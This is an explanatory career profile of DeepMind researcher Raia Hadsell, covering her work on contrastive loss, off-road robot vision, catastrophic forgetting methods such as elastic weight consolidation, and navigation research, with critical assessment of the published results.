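# Raia Hadsell's career: from philosophy at Reed College to vice president of research at Google DeepMind

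## How did a philosophy student become a robotics researcher?

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where she helps lead a research division called the Frontier AI unit. She became known for her work on robots that navigate by sight and on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill when it trains on a new one.

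Hadsell studied at Reed College, a liberal arts college in Oregon, in the 1990s and turned to computer science in the early 2000s. Her doctoral thesis at New York University (NYU) is dated September 2008. She then held a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon University and a research job at SRI International, a non-profit research institute, before joining DeepMind in London in early 2014. Most of this outline comes from a 2026 speaker biography published by MIT Technology Review. Whole sentences of it also appear in a 2017 biography published by TEDxExeter, a public-speaking event in England. Hosts usually print what speakers send them, so the two biographies should count as one source, probably Hadsell herself.

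### Some terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the program does its job badly at first. Training means feeding it examples, using a formula called a loss to measure how bad each answer is, and shifting every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions the network becomes useful, although nobody has written down the rule it follows.

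In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers. A numerical reward, such as the score in a video game, goes up when the system acts well.

Much of Hadsell's doctoral work was on how to train a neural network to produce embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such as an image or a sentence. Similar inputs should have embeddings that are close together, and so should two photographs of the same person, even if the lighting differs and the person wears sunglasses in only one.

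According to her biographies, Hadsell went to DeepMind to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

### A change of subject

Both biographies say Hadsell's degree from Reed was in religion and philosophy, but neither gives a year. In *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, a talk at the AI Engineer conference that the conference also published as an article, Hadsell (2026) described her subject slightly differently, as philosophy of religion, and said she studied it in the 1990s. Both biographies describe her as "veering off-course" into computer science, and the TEDxExeter version adds "on-course?" in brackets.

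Hadsell explained the change in an undated profile by Nesta, a British innovation charity. She grew up among puzzles, and her parents were good enough at them to win a car. She wanted a career with a large effect on the world, one in which she could "learn provable, scientific things while also being creative". More specifically, she found the idea of "algorithms that learn from their own observations in the world" compelling. She gave these reasons in hindsight, when she was already running a team of ten at DeepMind, so they may be neater than her reasons at the time. But the phrase about learning from observation closely fits the robot in her thesis.

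Hadsell's philosophy degree may have left one trace in her research, though the Nesta profile doesn't mention Reed and the biographies treat the degree as a charming oddity. Her doctoral thesis, *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot* (Hadsell, 2008), opens with a section on the "motivation and philosophy" of robot perception, which begins with animals. She observed that the longer the range of a sense, the less reliable it tends to be: distant sight is less trustworthy than close sight, and close sight less than touch. Infants check what they see by putting it in their mouths, and rats make up for poor long-range sight with smell and whiskers. A robot that had to move around under the same constraints might therefore help explain how perception works in us. The argument is scientific, but it uses the robot to approach an older question about minds.

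### Teaching a network to compare

Hadsell spent five years at NYU under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. These neural networks pass the same small filters over a whole image, so they can detect a pattern wherever it appears. In her acknowledgments, she thanked him for "each and every argument I've lost with Yann".

The first problem was verifying a person's identity from a photograph of their face. An ordinary classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories and needs examples of every category in advance, so it can't verify someone who was not in the training set. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (2005), Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun instead trained a network to judge whether two photographs show the same person, even if that person was not in the training set. They used a Siamese network, which consists of two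 copies of one neural network with the same weights. Each copy turns one photograph into an embedding, and the distance between the two embeddings is used to decide whether the faces match. LeCun and others had used the same design in 1993 to check signatures.

The thesis includes tests on people the network had not seen in training. In a test on only five people from an easy collection of portraits, with the system set to accept 5 per cent of impostors, it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine matches. At the same setting, it rejected 19 per cent in a test on 40 people from a harder collection, where scarves or sunglasses covered part of many faces. The method generalised to strangers, but a door lock built on it would often have refused entry to the right people.

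The paper for which other researchers cite this period of her work came a year later. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, kept the twin networks and gave them a simple loss, the contrastive loss. Take a pair of inputs, and let D be the distance between their embeddings. Someone has marked the pair as similar or dissimilar. The loss is then

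- for a similar pair, ½ D²
- for a dissimilar pair, ½ (max(0, m − D))²

where m, the margin, is a distance fixed in advance. Suppose m = 1. A similar pair at distance 0.4 costs half of 0.16, which is 0.08, and training will pull the two closer. A dissimilar pair at the same distance costs half of 0.36, which is 0.18, and training will push them apart. A dissimilar pair at distance 1.2 is already beyond the margin and costs nothing, so training leaves it alone.

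The second line is needed because the first alone has a trivial solution. The network could give every input the same embedding, which would make all distances zero and the result worthless. Hadsell and her coauthors compared the balance between the two lines to a system of springs. Springs that only pull connect similar points, and springs that only push connect dissimilar ones. The push is strongest when the points coincide and disappears once they are m apart. Each point is attached to many springs, and training moves the points toward an arrangement in which the forces cancel out.

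The method was flexible because the marks could come from any source. In one experiment, the inputs were handwritten 4s and 9s, along with copies of each shifted three or six pixels left or right. When Hadsell and her coauthors marked images as similar only if their pixels were close, the embeddings fell into five separate clumps, one for each position. They then added pairs that matched each digit with its own shifted copies and with those of its nearest neighbours. The clumps disappeared, and versions of the same character landed together regardless of their position in the frame.

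A second experiment used 972 pictures of a single airplane, taken from 18 directions and 9 heights under 6 kinds of lighting. Two pictures counted as similar if the camera had been in neighbouring positions, regardless of the light. The network compressed each picture into three numbers. Plotted as points in space, the numbers for pictures it had not trained on formed a rough cylinder, with the camera's direction changing around the cylinder and its height changing along the length. Lighting had no effect on a picture's position.

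The cylinder is more impressive than the network's insensitivity to lighting, which Hadsell and her coauthors had built into the list of pairs. The list recorded only which pictures were neighbours, and the network assembled that information into a correct overall map of where the camera had been. An established method, locally linear embedding, arranged the same pictures by lighting even when it had the same list. It also couldn't place a new picture without redoing the whole calculation, whereas a trained network simply takes the picture as input. But the evidence is narrow, since it covers only two digits and one airplane, and the results are plots without error rates.

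Hadsell's biographies also say, loosely, that Siamese networks are "often called a 'triplet loss' today". *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) lists the 2006 paper among the Siamese methods trained with a contrastive loss and presents the triplet as a different approach. A triplet consists of a reference input, a second input similar to it, and a third that is dissimilar. The usual triplet loss depends only on how the two distances from the reference compare, and it is zero when the dissimilar input is farther away than the similar one by at least a set margin. If the similar input is at distance 3, the dissimilar one is at 4.5, and the margin is 1, the triplet loss is zero because the gap is 1.5. The contrastive loss for the similar pair alone is 4.5, half the squared distance, because it penalizes any distance between similar inputs. The two methods do belong to one family,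 which is presumably all the biographies mean. In her 2026 talk, Hadsell traced a line from her Siamese networks to current embedding models such as Google's Gemini Embedding 2.

### Seeing past ten metres

The 2006 paper closes by suggesting that a robot might learn its position and heading from sequences of images. The laboratory already had a robot from Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, in which competing teams wrote software for the same small off-road vehicle. Hadsell credited LAGR with having "inspired, and funded" much of her research, and also with "frustration, despair, and frozen fingers". She came to robotics partly because of this grant and the hard problem that came with it.

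The vehicle had two pairs of stereo cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and a bumper. Stereo vision works out distance from the differences between two views, which are too small to be reliable beyond 10 or 12 metres. A robot that depends on it therefore turns into dead ends that a person would have noticed from the start. People can pick out a distant path without stereo vision, even in a single photograph, because they know what paths look like.

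Hadsell's solution was to have the robot learn what paths look like as it went along. Other teams also used this method, called near-to-far learning, mostly with simple colour cues.

1. The stereo system examines the nearby ground and sorts patches of the image into five categories, from clear ground to solid obstacle. One category is for the line where an obstacle meets the ground.
2. The software rescales the image so that a tree 30 metres off appears as tall as a tree 5 metres off. Otherwise lessons learned close up would not carry over.
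3. A convolutional network turns each patch into an embedding of 100 numbers. This network did its training beforehand, and its weights stay fixed on the drive.
4. A much simpler classifier learns to predict the stereo categories from the embeddings. It retrains on every frame, using a short memory of recent examples.
5. The classifier then labels the whole image out to the horizon, and the labels go into a map for planning the route.

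The third step uses the contrastive loss again. To train one version of the fixed network, the team collected pairs of patches that showed the same spot on the ground from different positions and marked them as similar. The network learned to ignore changes in viewpoint and light, as it had with the airplane.

Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues reported in *Online Learning for Offroad Robots* (2007) that an earlier version of the system could recognise obstacles and paths at 30 to 40 metres. In the 2009 journal article, *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving*, Hadsell, Ben and colleagues put the range at "up to the horizon".

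To measure accuracy, the team marked 160 frames by hand. The best network, trained with the contrastive loss and then briefly tuned on labelled examples, got 7.86 per cent of the image wrong, while a network trained only on labelled examples got 12.36 per cent wrong. That gap supports the thesis's main technical conclusion, that features for natural scenes should not be learned from labels alone. The case for the contrastive loss in particular is weaker, since a rival method that learns by reconstructing its input reached an error of 8.46 per cent after the same kind of tuning. When the team switched off retraining, the error rose to 12.64 per cent, so learning on the move helped a good deal. (The text and the chart's caption disagree about which tuned network this last test used.) Oddly, the stereo system, which was the classifier's only source of training labels, did worse on the hand-marked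 frames than the classifier did. Hadsell's explanation was that the classifier smoothed out noise in the stereo labels.

The team also ran the robot on four outdoor courses and recorded how long it took, how far it travelled, and how often someone had to rescue it.

| Course | Time without long-range vision | Time with | Distance without | Distance with | Rescues without | Rescues with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
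| 1. Narrow path through scrub | 321 s | 155.5 s | 271.9 m | 166.8 m | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Wide path beside a dead end | 196.1 s | 142.2 s | 207.5 m | 165.1 m | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Zigzag between clearings | 123.7 s | 108.7 s | 122.9 m | 113.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Around a barrier of tall grass | 503.8 s | 254.2 s | 479.2 m | 314.0 m | 1 | 0 |

In total, long-range vision cut the driving time by 42 per cent and the distance by 30 per cent. The thesis's summary line gives "improvements" of 173.2 and 142.3 per cent, but these are the totals without long-range vision as percentages of the totals with it. The line also gives four rescues, while the rows contain five.

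There is little doubt that seeing farther helped. On the second course, the short-sighted robot turned straight into the dead end and got stuck in the scrub, while the long-sighted one drove past. The size of the benefit is less certain. On the first three courses, the comparison robot could detect obstacles only within 5 metres, about half the range that stereo allows. On the fourth, which accounted for just over half of the total time saved, the comparison was with a different program, the baseline software from Carnegie Mellon. The thesis also gives only one figure for each course and setting, with no indication of how much repeated runs would vary.

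Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009) reported in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* that a system from another laboratory, SRI International, beat all nine other teams in the programme's final blind tests.

Hadsell's thesis won a prize, which her biographies call the Outstanding Dissertation award of 2009 without naming who gave it. The most likely candidate is the Janet Fabri Prize, which goes each year to the most outstanding dissertation in NYU's computer science department, according to the Courant Institute's *Student and Postdoc Prizes and Fellowships*. This is an inference from the matching description and department, not from a record of the award.

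### Carnegie Mellon, SRI and the move to London

Hadsell next worked with Drew Bagnell and Martial Hebert at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon, the university that had built the LAGR vehicle. She again studied what a robot can know about ground it has barely seen, but this time she focused on the ground's shape. A 3D sensor returns many points from nearby ground, fewer from farther away, and none from behind a hump. *Accurate rough terrain estimation with space-carving kernels* (Hadsell, Bagnell and colleagues, 2009) fitted a continuous surface through such points, with upper and lower bounds on where the ground could be. The method also used lines of sight, since the ground must lie below any line along which the sensor has a clear view of a distant point. A journal version, *Space-carving Kernels for Accurate Rough Terrain Estimation* (Hadsell, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010), followed.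 The method ran in real time, which a moving robot requires.

She then joined the vision and robotics group at SRI International in Princeton, New Jersey. In a project from that period, described in *Long-Range Pedestrian Detection Using Stereo and a Cascade of Convolutional Network Classifiers*, Kira, Hadsell and colleagues (2012) used stereo to find upright shapes and a convolutional network to decide which were people. For the most distant pedestrians, they trained a second network that relied on appearance alone. Her thesis had also used stereo at close range and learned appearance at long range. The team ran the system on two robots with different lenses.

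By 2014, she had worked for about a decade on machines that learn to see outdoors. DeepMind, by her later account a company of some 30 to 40 people, was better known for games. According to her TEDxExeter biography, she joined because she felt that her interests in robotics, neural networks and "real world learning systems" matched the agenda of "Demis, Shane, Koray" and others on the original team. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had co-founded the company. She already knew Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been on the LAGR team at NYU, and she credits him in her thesis with a share in the chapter on long-range vision.

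## What did she contribute to the problem of networks that forget?

The robot in Hadsell's thesis kept learning while it drove, but only in its small classifier. At DeepMind, she studied what happens when the main network must keep learning too. Catastrophic forgetting then hinders continual learning, which means learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones.

In Tom Chivers's article *How DeepMind is Reinventing the Robot* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2021), Hadsell gave the example of a program that could win every match of the video game Pong 20 to zero. After a little training on another game, such as Breakout, its performance at Pong would "go off a cliff", and it would lose every match 20 to zero.

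### Why new training overwrites old skills

A neural network spreads what it has learned over many weights, and different skills use the same ones. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a review of the problem, traces forgetting to this overlap. When training moves from task A to task B, each step shifts every weight to reduce the errors on B. The loss for B contains no term for A, so training changes the weights A depends on as freely as those it hardly uses.

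If the examples for both tasks are available, training on a mixture of them will find weights that suit both. But as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), this requires storing the old examples and replaying them with every new task, and the store grows with the number of tasks. Another solution is to save a separate set of weights for each task. Chivers objected that in an unstructured environment nobody knows in advance what all the tasks will be, and that a skill stored on its own can't help with the next one.

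Relearning is especially slow for a robot. If a robot takes three seconds to pick up a cup, it can try only 20 times a minute, whereas a simulated game can run thousands of times in that minute.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs no old examples. They took the idea from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow, and they stay enlarged for months even if the mouse learns other things. When experimenters erased only the enlarged parts, the mouse lost the skill. EWC is meant to do the equivalent in a neural network by making the important weights harder to change.

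The method relies on the fact that a large network can do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. Some settings near those that work for task A probably also work for task B, and the method looks for them.

1. Train the network on task A and record the final value of every weight.
2. For each weight, estimate how much task A depends on it. The estimate, F, is the Fisher information: roughly, how sharply the network's answers on task A respond when the weight changes slightly. It is cheap to compute because it uses the same slopes that training uses.
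3. Train on task B, but add a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the sum, over all the weights, of (λ/2) × F × (new value − old value)².

The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If λ = 1 and two weights each move by 0.5, the squared movement is 0.25 for both, but a weight with F = 10 adds 1.25 to the loss and a weight with F = 0.1 adds only 0.0125. If task B's own loss is lowest when each weight has risen by 1, and grows as half the squared distance from that point, then with the penalty the important weight settles after a rise of about 0.09 and the unimportant one after a rise of about 0.91, so training on B mostly changes the weights that matter less to task A.

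The authors explained the formula with springs, as Hadsell had in her 2006 paper on embeddings. A spring ties each weight to its old value, and F is the stiffness of that spring.

The formula has a justification in probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a setting of the weights, given the data for both tasks, is the sum of two terms and a constant. The first term measures how well the weights explain the data for B, which is what ordinary training on B maximizes. The second measures how probable the weights were given the data for A, and it contains everything the network needs to remember. Nobody can compute this second term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrow where F is large. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, which gives the penalty.

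The approximation is crude because it treats the weights one by one, although they work in combination, and because it measures F at a single point. Hadsell and her coauthors called their reliance on a point estimate "a significant weakness".

### Scrambled digits and Atari games

The first test in the 2016 preprint used images of handwritten digits. For each new task, the team rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the network had to learn to recognize the ten digits again. After a fixed amount of training on one rearrangement, the network never trained on it again.

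With ordinary training, accuracy on the first scramble collapsed once training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second scramble properly. EWC learned the second scramble and stayed accurate on the first. The comparison between the two penalties is the most informative part of the experiment because it isolates the effect of F, showing that the method has to select which weights to hold back. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on only two scrambles, while EWC learned a longer series with a modest increase in errors.

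Atari games were much harder. The team built on DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learns to play from the screen and the score. For each set of ten games, they drew at random from 19 that the network could play at human level when it trained on a single game. The program played the ten games in random order, for long stretches, and returned to each several times. The team scored each game 0 for random play and 1 for human level or better, which made 10 the maximum total. They averaged the totals over ten sets of games, with four runs per set.

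Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, meaning the program never retained more than about one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

Other features of the program also contributed to this result. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, some of them reserved for particular games, and it kept a separate store of recent experience for each game. It also had a module that inferred which game was on the screen, though supplying the correct answer helped only modestly. Still, *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, DeepMind's account for general readers by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), labels the failing program "no penalty", which suggests that the penalty made the difference.

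The team also checked whether F picks out the right weights. They trained a network on Breakout and added random noise to its weights. The score fell less when the noise spared the weights with high F than when it was spread evenly, so F does carry information about which weights matter. But the score also fell when they confined the noise to changes that should have been completely harmless according to F. The method therefore underestimated the damage that overwriting some weights could do, and the team thought this was probably its chief limitation.

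The journal version, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), added a simpler experiment that shows a different limit. A small network with 1,000 connections had to memorise a stream of random patterns. EWC preserved more patterns than ordinary training did as their number approached the network's capacity, but fewer once the number exceeded it. Chivers described the same trade-off in a column for UnHerd, a British online magazine, writing that a network becomes more skilled but less able to learn as it protects more connections. Hadsell, whom he had interviewed about 18 months earlier, had speculated that people remember nothing of their first years because in an infant's brain "everything is connected and nothing is protected".

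### Progressive networks

Six months before the EWC preprint, much of the same team had published a more drastic solution. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave every task a network of its own, which they called a column. When the first column finishes training, its weights freeze for good. A second column then starts from random weights, with sideways connections from the first. Each layer of the new column computes

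f(W × h_new + U × h_old)

where h_new is the output of the layer below in the new column, h_old is the output of the corresponding layer in the old one, and f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and U and leaves the old column alone. The new column can use an old feature, such as a detector for a moving ball, or it can ignore it. A third column has connections from both earlier ones, and so on.

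Because the design makes forgetting impossible, the experiments tested whether old columns help with new games. The team compared the average score during training with that of an ordinary network trained from scratch on the new game. The table gives the mean results as percentages, with medians in brackets.

| Method | Altered versions of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no earlier training | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
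| Old network, all weights retrained | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| New column beside a frozen random one | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| New column beside a frozen trained one | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

The mean of 491 per cent overstates the typical gain in the mazes. The median there is 115, so a few very large gains must have pulled up the mean. Adding a frozen column of random weights, which had learned nothing, was enough to raise the mean to 185 in the mazes and 134 on Pong, so some of the benefit came from the extra network structure. All of these figures are also averages of the best three of 25 runs. The table supports the more modest conclusion that progressive networks learned new games about as well as retraining did, and sometimes better. They also kept the old skill, which retraining destroys.

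The network grows with each task, so ten tasks need ten columns, plus the connections between them. Rusu and colleagues found that the network used only a fraction of each new column, and less as columns accumulated, so they suggested pruning or compression. Someone also has to specify the current task so that the network uses the right column. These drawbacks did not rule out practical use with a few tasks, and DeepMind later tried the design on a real robot arm.

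### Distillation and Distral

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) had already addressed compression. It started with networks that had learned to play Atari games, then trained a new network to copy an old one's policy, or rule for choosing actions. The new network was much smaller but played at the same level. One network could also learn from several single-game networks at once, and it outperformed both those networks and a network trained on all the games together from the start.

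Distillation gets several skills into one network, but it doesn't let a network learn them one after another, because the copying needs data from every game. *Progressive Neural Networks* makes this objection. A later method combined the group's ideas. An active column learns the new task, distillation copies the result into a permanent network, and a modified form of EWC protects what that network has already learned.

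Hadsell was also a co-author of *Distral* (2017), which dealt with a related problem. When one network trains on several tasks at once, the adjustments for one can act as noise for the others, or one task can dominate. Distral gives each task its own policy and adds a shared one. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), training places the shared policy at the centre of the task policies and keeps each of them close to it. Behaviour that is useful in every task, such as getting down a corridor, can then spread through the shared policy without making the task policies identical. In 3D environments, Distral learned faster and more stably than a standard algorithm trained on all the tasks together.

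### Who did the work

*Hadsell, Raia*, a speaker biography on a site run by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, says that she "has proposed" policy distillation, progressive nets and EWC. It mentions no collaborators, but the papers have nine, eight and fourteen authors respectively, and Hadsell is named last on each. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher, who may have set the direction, supervised the work or both, but the order of names doesn't show who had the idea.

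The evidence of Hadsell's role is better for EWC, because the journal required a statement of who did what. The statement by Kirkpatrick and colleagues lists her among the nine people who contributed to the algorithm's design and the six who wrote the paper, but not among the seven who carried out the experiments. James Kirkpatrick, the first-named author, was the contact for questions. Andrei Rusu, Guillaume Desjardins, Kirkpatrick, Razvan Pascanu and Hadsell appear on all three papers, so it is fair to say she "proposed" the methods as a senior member of a small, stable group, but misleading to suggest she did so alone.

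### The critics

The derivation of EWC covers two tasks, A and B. For a third task, the 2016 preprint uses a separate penalty for each earlier task to keep the network close to what it learned for both. Huszár showed in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that using both penalties counts task A twice.

An example with one weight shows why. Suppose the best value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and both tasks matter equally. After A, the weight is at 0. Training on B with the penalty moves it to 0.5, a fair compromise. For task C, EWC attaches one spring at 0 and another at 0.5, which together pull the weight toward 0.25. This counts A twice, because 0.5 already takes A into account. Huszár's correction is to keep only one spring, at the latest value, with the stiffnesses added up, so the weight is pulled toward 0.5. This also saves memory, because the network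 stores only one set of old values instead of one for every task.

Huszár conceded that careful tuning of λ could offset the bias, so experiments might never reveal it. A version of his note appeared in 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the EWC paper, and the EWC team replied there, defending their penalty on empirical grounds. Huszár was right about the mathematics, but that doesn't settle how much the error affects results in practice, and later researchers tested both versions. *Self-Net* compared them on scrambled digits, calling the corrected version Online EWC. Its own method, which compresses each task's network into 20 numbers and rebuilds it on demand, beat both by a wide margin.

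A more damaging criticism came from van de Ven and Tolias (2019), who pointed out in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that researchers were using the same data for problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3. In the easiest version of the test, someone tells the network which pair the digit belongs to, and it only has to choose within that pair. In the hardest version, where EWC did badly, the network must pick from all four digits.

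*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, attributes the difficulty to classes that the network never sees together. While the network was learning 0 and 1, it didn't need to learn what separates a 0 from a 2, and by the time the 2s arrived, the 0s were no longer in the training data. EWC can't solve this because it only protects the weights that encode distinctions the network has already learned. The scrambled-digit test had hidden this weakness because every task included all ten digits.

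Some of the bad results may have come from how EWC was implemented. *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines* reports that common implementations significantly underestimated EWC's performance on at least some tasks, because they needed a small change to identify which weights to protect. The original finding has held up on tasks like those in the original paper. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), whose replication has the same title as the EWC paper, trained networks on scrambled and rotated digits and again found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

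### Continual learning in large models

The 2016 results are now of historical interest, but the method is still used, for example in *SynSAM*, a system that outlines the zones of the prostate in medical scans. The method suits small devices because it needs no stored examples, according to *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a 2026 review, but it breaks down as the tasks become less similar.

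Large language models mostly avoid forgetting by training on an enormous mixture of text before release, which is the older method of shuffling all the data together. The problem returns when someone adds to what they have learned. Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added combinations of Galician, Swahili and Urdu to existing models. Further training on the new languages alone made the models worse at the old ones, and replaying the original data was impossible because developers rarely release it. The best compromise was to freeze the model and train small add-on modules in its first and last layers only. This resembles progressive networks more than EWC, although the add-on modules are far smaller than a progressive network's columns.

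In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework*, by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, still described deployed language models as "largely static", with knowledge that stops at a fixed date. It proposed a sleep phase in which a model takes in new facts while limiting the damage to old ones. DeepMind's 2017 article on EWC had also mentioned sleep. It explained that the brain protects individual connections and also moves memories from fast-learning regions to slow-learning ones through recall, sometimes in dreams, and that EWC copied only the first process.

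Models have recently become much better at learning from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Ou found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. The Pong player, by contrast, lost everything it had learned after a little training on Breakout. But a model can improve over ten games without changing its weights if its input includes a record of the earlier games. What it learns from them is then not stored in the weights, where later training could overwrite it.

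## How did she rise from research scientist to vice president?

As Hadsell became known among researchers for her work on forgetting, she also took on more responsibility at DeepMind. At one point she led a team of ten, and by 2026 she was helping to lead about a thousand people.

### Job titles

Event hosts' biographies of Hadsell show when she held a post but not when she got it. In 2017 she was a senior research scientist on the Deep Learning team, according to the biography that TEDxExeter printed with her talk, *Artificial intelligence, video games and the mysteries of the mind* (2017). The episode notes for DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still listed her as a research scientist in August 2019, but they used that label for four of the five guests, so it may not have been her exact title.

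In the undated Nesta profile, Hadsell leads a team of ten building systems with several cognitive skills, inspired partly by the brains of mammals. This work fits the navigation research she published in 2017 and 2018, so the profile probably dates from the late 2010s.

CERN's page, which calls her director of robotics, is also undated. It is on the website of Sparks!, a science forum whose first meeting, on "future intelligence", CERN scheduled for September 2021. The biography doesn't mention *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal she helped launch that December and has mentioned in most biographies since. This also suggests that the page dates from 2021. A talk notice on Robohub, a robotics website, also calls her director of robotics.

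She became a vice president sometime between 2022 and May 2024, when she gave a keynote at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Her title appears in the biography accompanying the talk, Hadsell (2024), *Learning through AI's winters and springs*. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023, but it isn't clear whether the merger had anything to do with her promotion.

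The 2026 biographies all describe Hadsell as a co-leader of the Frontier AI unit, but none names the other leader. One of them is in Air Street Press' *Announcing Raia Hadsell (Google DeepMind) at RAAIS 2026*, which advertised a talk on 12 June.

| When she held it | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Senior research scientist | Hadsell, TEDxExeter biography |
| Probably late 2010s | Leader of a team of ten | Nesta |
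| Probably 2021 | Director of robotics | CERN |
| 2022 | Senior director, research and robotics | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2024 | Vice president of research | Hadsell, ICLR biography |
| By June 2026 | Vice president of research and co-leader of the Frontier AI unit | Air Street Press |

People still doubted that Hadsell was technical when she was running a team. She told Nesta that after she explained her research, someone might ask whether she actually wrote code. She called it "a slap in the face" and didn't believe a man in her position would get the same question.

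### Finding the way without a map

DeepMind's navigation research began in 2015. Piotr Mirowski is the first author of two of the main papers, and Hadsell is the last author of both. In his profile on AMiner, a database of researchers, Mirowski writes that he worked on navigation in Hadsell's and Shakir Mohamed's teams.

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2017), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues put a program in 3D mazes, which it saw only from the inside. It received small rewards for collecting fruit and a large one for reaching a goal. Each time it reached the goal, it was moved somewhere else in the maze and had to find the goal again, so it could collect more reward if it remembered the way.

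Reinforcement learning is slow in a maze because most steps bring no reward, so the program gets little information about what it should have done. The team therefore gave the program two extra tasks, which were to estimate at every step how far away things were and whether it had been in the same spot before. Errors on these tasks changed many of the same weights that the program used to choose its actions, so it kept learning even when it found no reward. As a result, it learned much faster and came close to human performance, even when the goal often moved.

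Estimating distances also helped the network more than receiving them as input. The robot in Hadsell's thesis had likewise used distance as a source of training labels.

The research then moved from artificial mazes to images of real cities. For *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues linked Google Street View photographs of parts of New York, London and Paris into networks of connected viewpoints. The program acted as a courier, without a map or any information about its own location. It received a destination, described only by its distance from a set of landmarks, and could turn or move forward to the next photograph. When it arrived, it got a reward and a new destination.

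The network had a shared part, which handled vision and movement, and a separate module for each city. To add a city, the team froze the shared part and trained a new module, much as a progressive network freezes its old columns. This worked better when the shared part had trained on more places and so had learned more about getting around cities in general. The program still needed a lot of practice in each new city, and its task was easier than navigating real streets. Street View photographs have no moving traffic, and the program jumped from one photograph to the next, so it didn't have to deal with obstacles such as kerbs.

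### Grid cells

Hadsell said the best-known of the navigation papers began by accident, because the team had not been looking for grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals. Each one fires at many places as the animal crosses a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Edvard and May-Britt Moser shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering grid cells. Many neuroscientists think the cells help an animal track its position from its own movements.

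In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (*Nature*, 2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to work out where a simulated rat was from only the rat's speed and turning rate. A person crossing a dark room keeps track of their position in a similar way. The network gave its answer as the activity of simulated place cells, each most active at one spot in the simulated room, and of cells that indicate which way the head is facing.

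The team then found that 129 of the 512 units in one layer of the network had activity patterns that resembled those of grid cells, although nobody had designed the network to produce them. The patterns appeared only when the team randomly switched off some of the layer's units during training, a common way to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit.

When the team built this network into a program that searched for goals in 3D environments, the program beat versions without the grid-like units and took shortcuts when new routes opened. Silencing the grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing other units, which is good evidence that the program used them. Hadsell is second to last in the paper's long author list, between Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, so she was one of several senior people on the project.

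It is less clear whether the result explains anything about rats. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the researchers had, in effect, built the grid cells in through their design choices, such as the form in which the network reports its position. Schaeffer and his coauthors trained thousands of networks with different choices. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Those that did needed particular kinds of simulated place cells, and the spacing of the grid depended on how wide the researchers had made those cells' firing fields. If most networks can do the task without grid cells, the task alone can't explain why brains have them.

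The published reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), came from Stanford researchers whose own grid-cell models were among those criticized. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues pointed out that they had already published a theory of which choices produce grid cells. They said the new experiments confirmed it, because grid cells appeared reliably when the theory predicted them and not otherwise.

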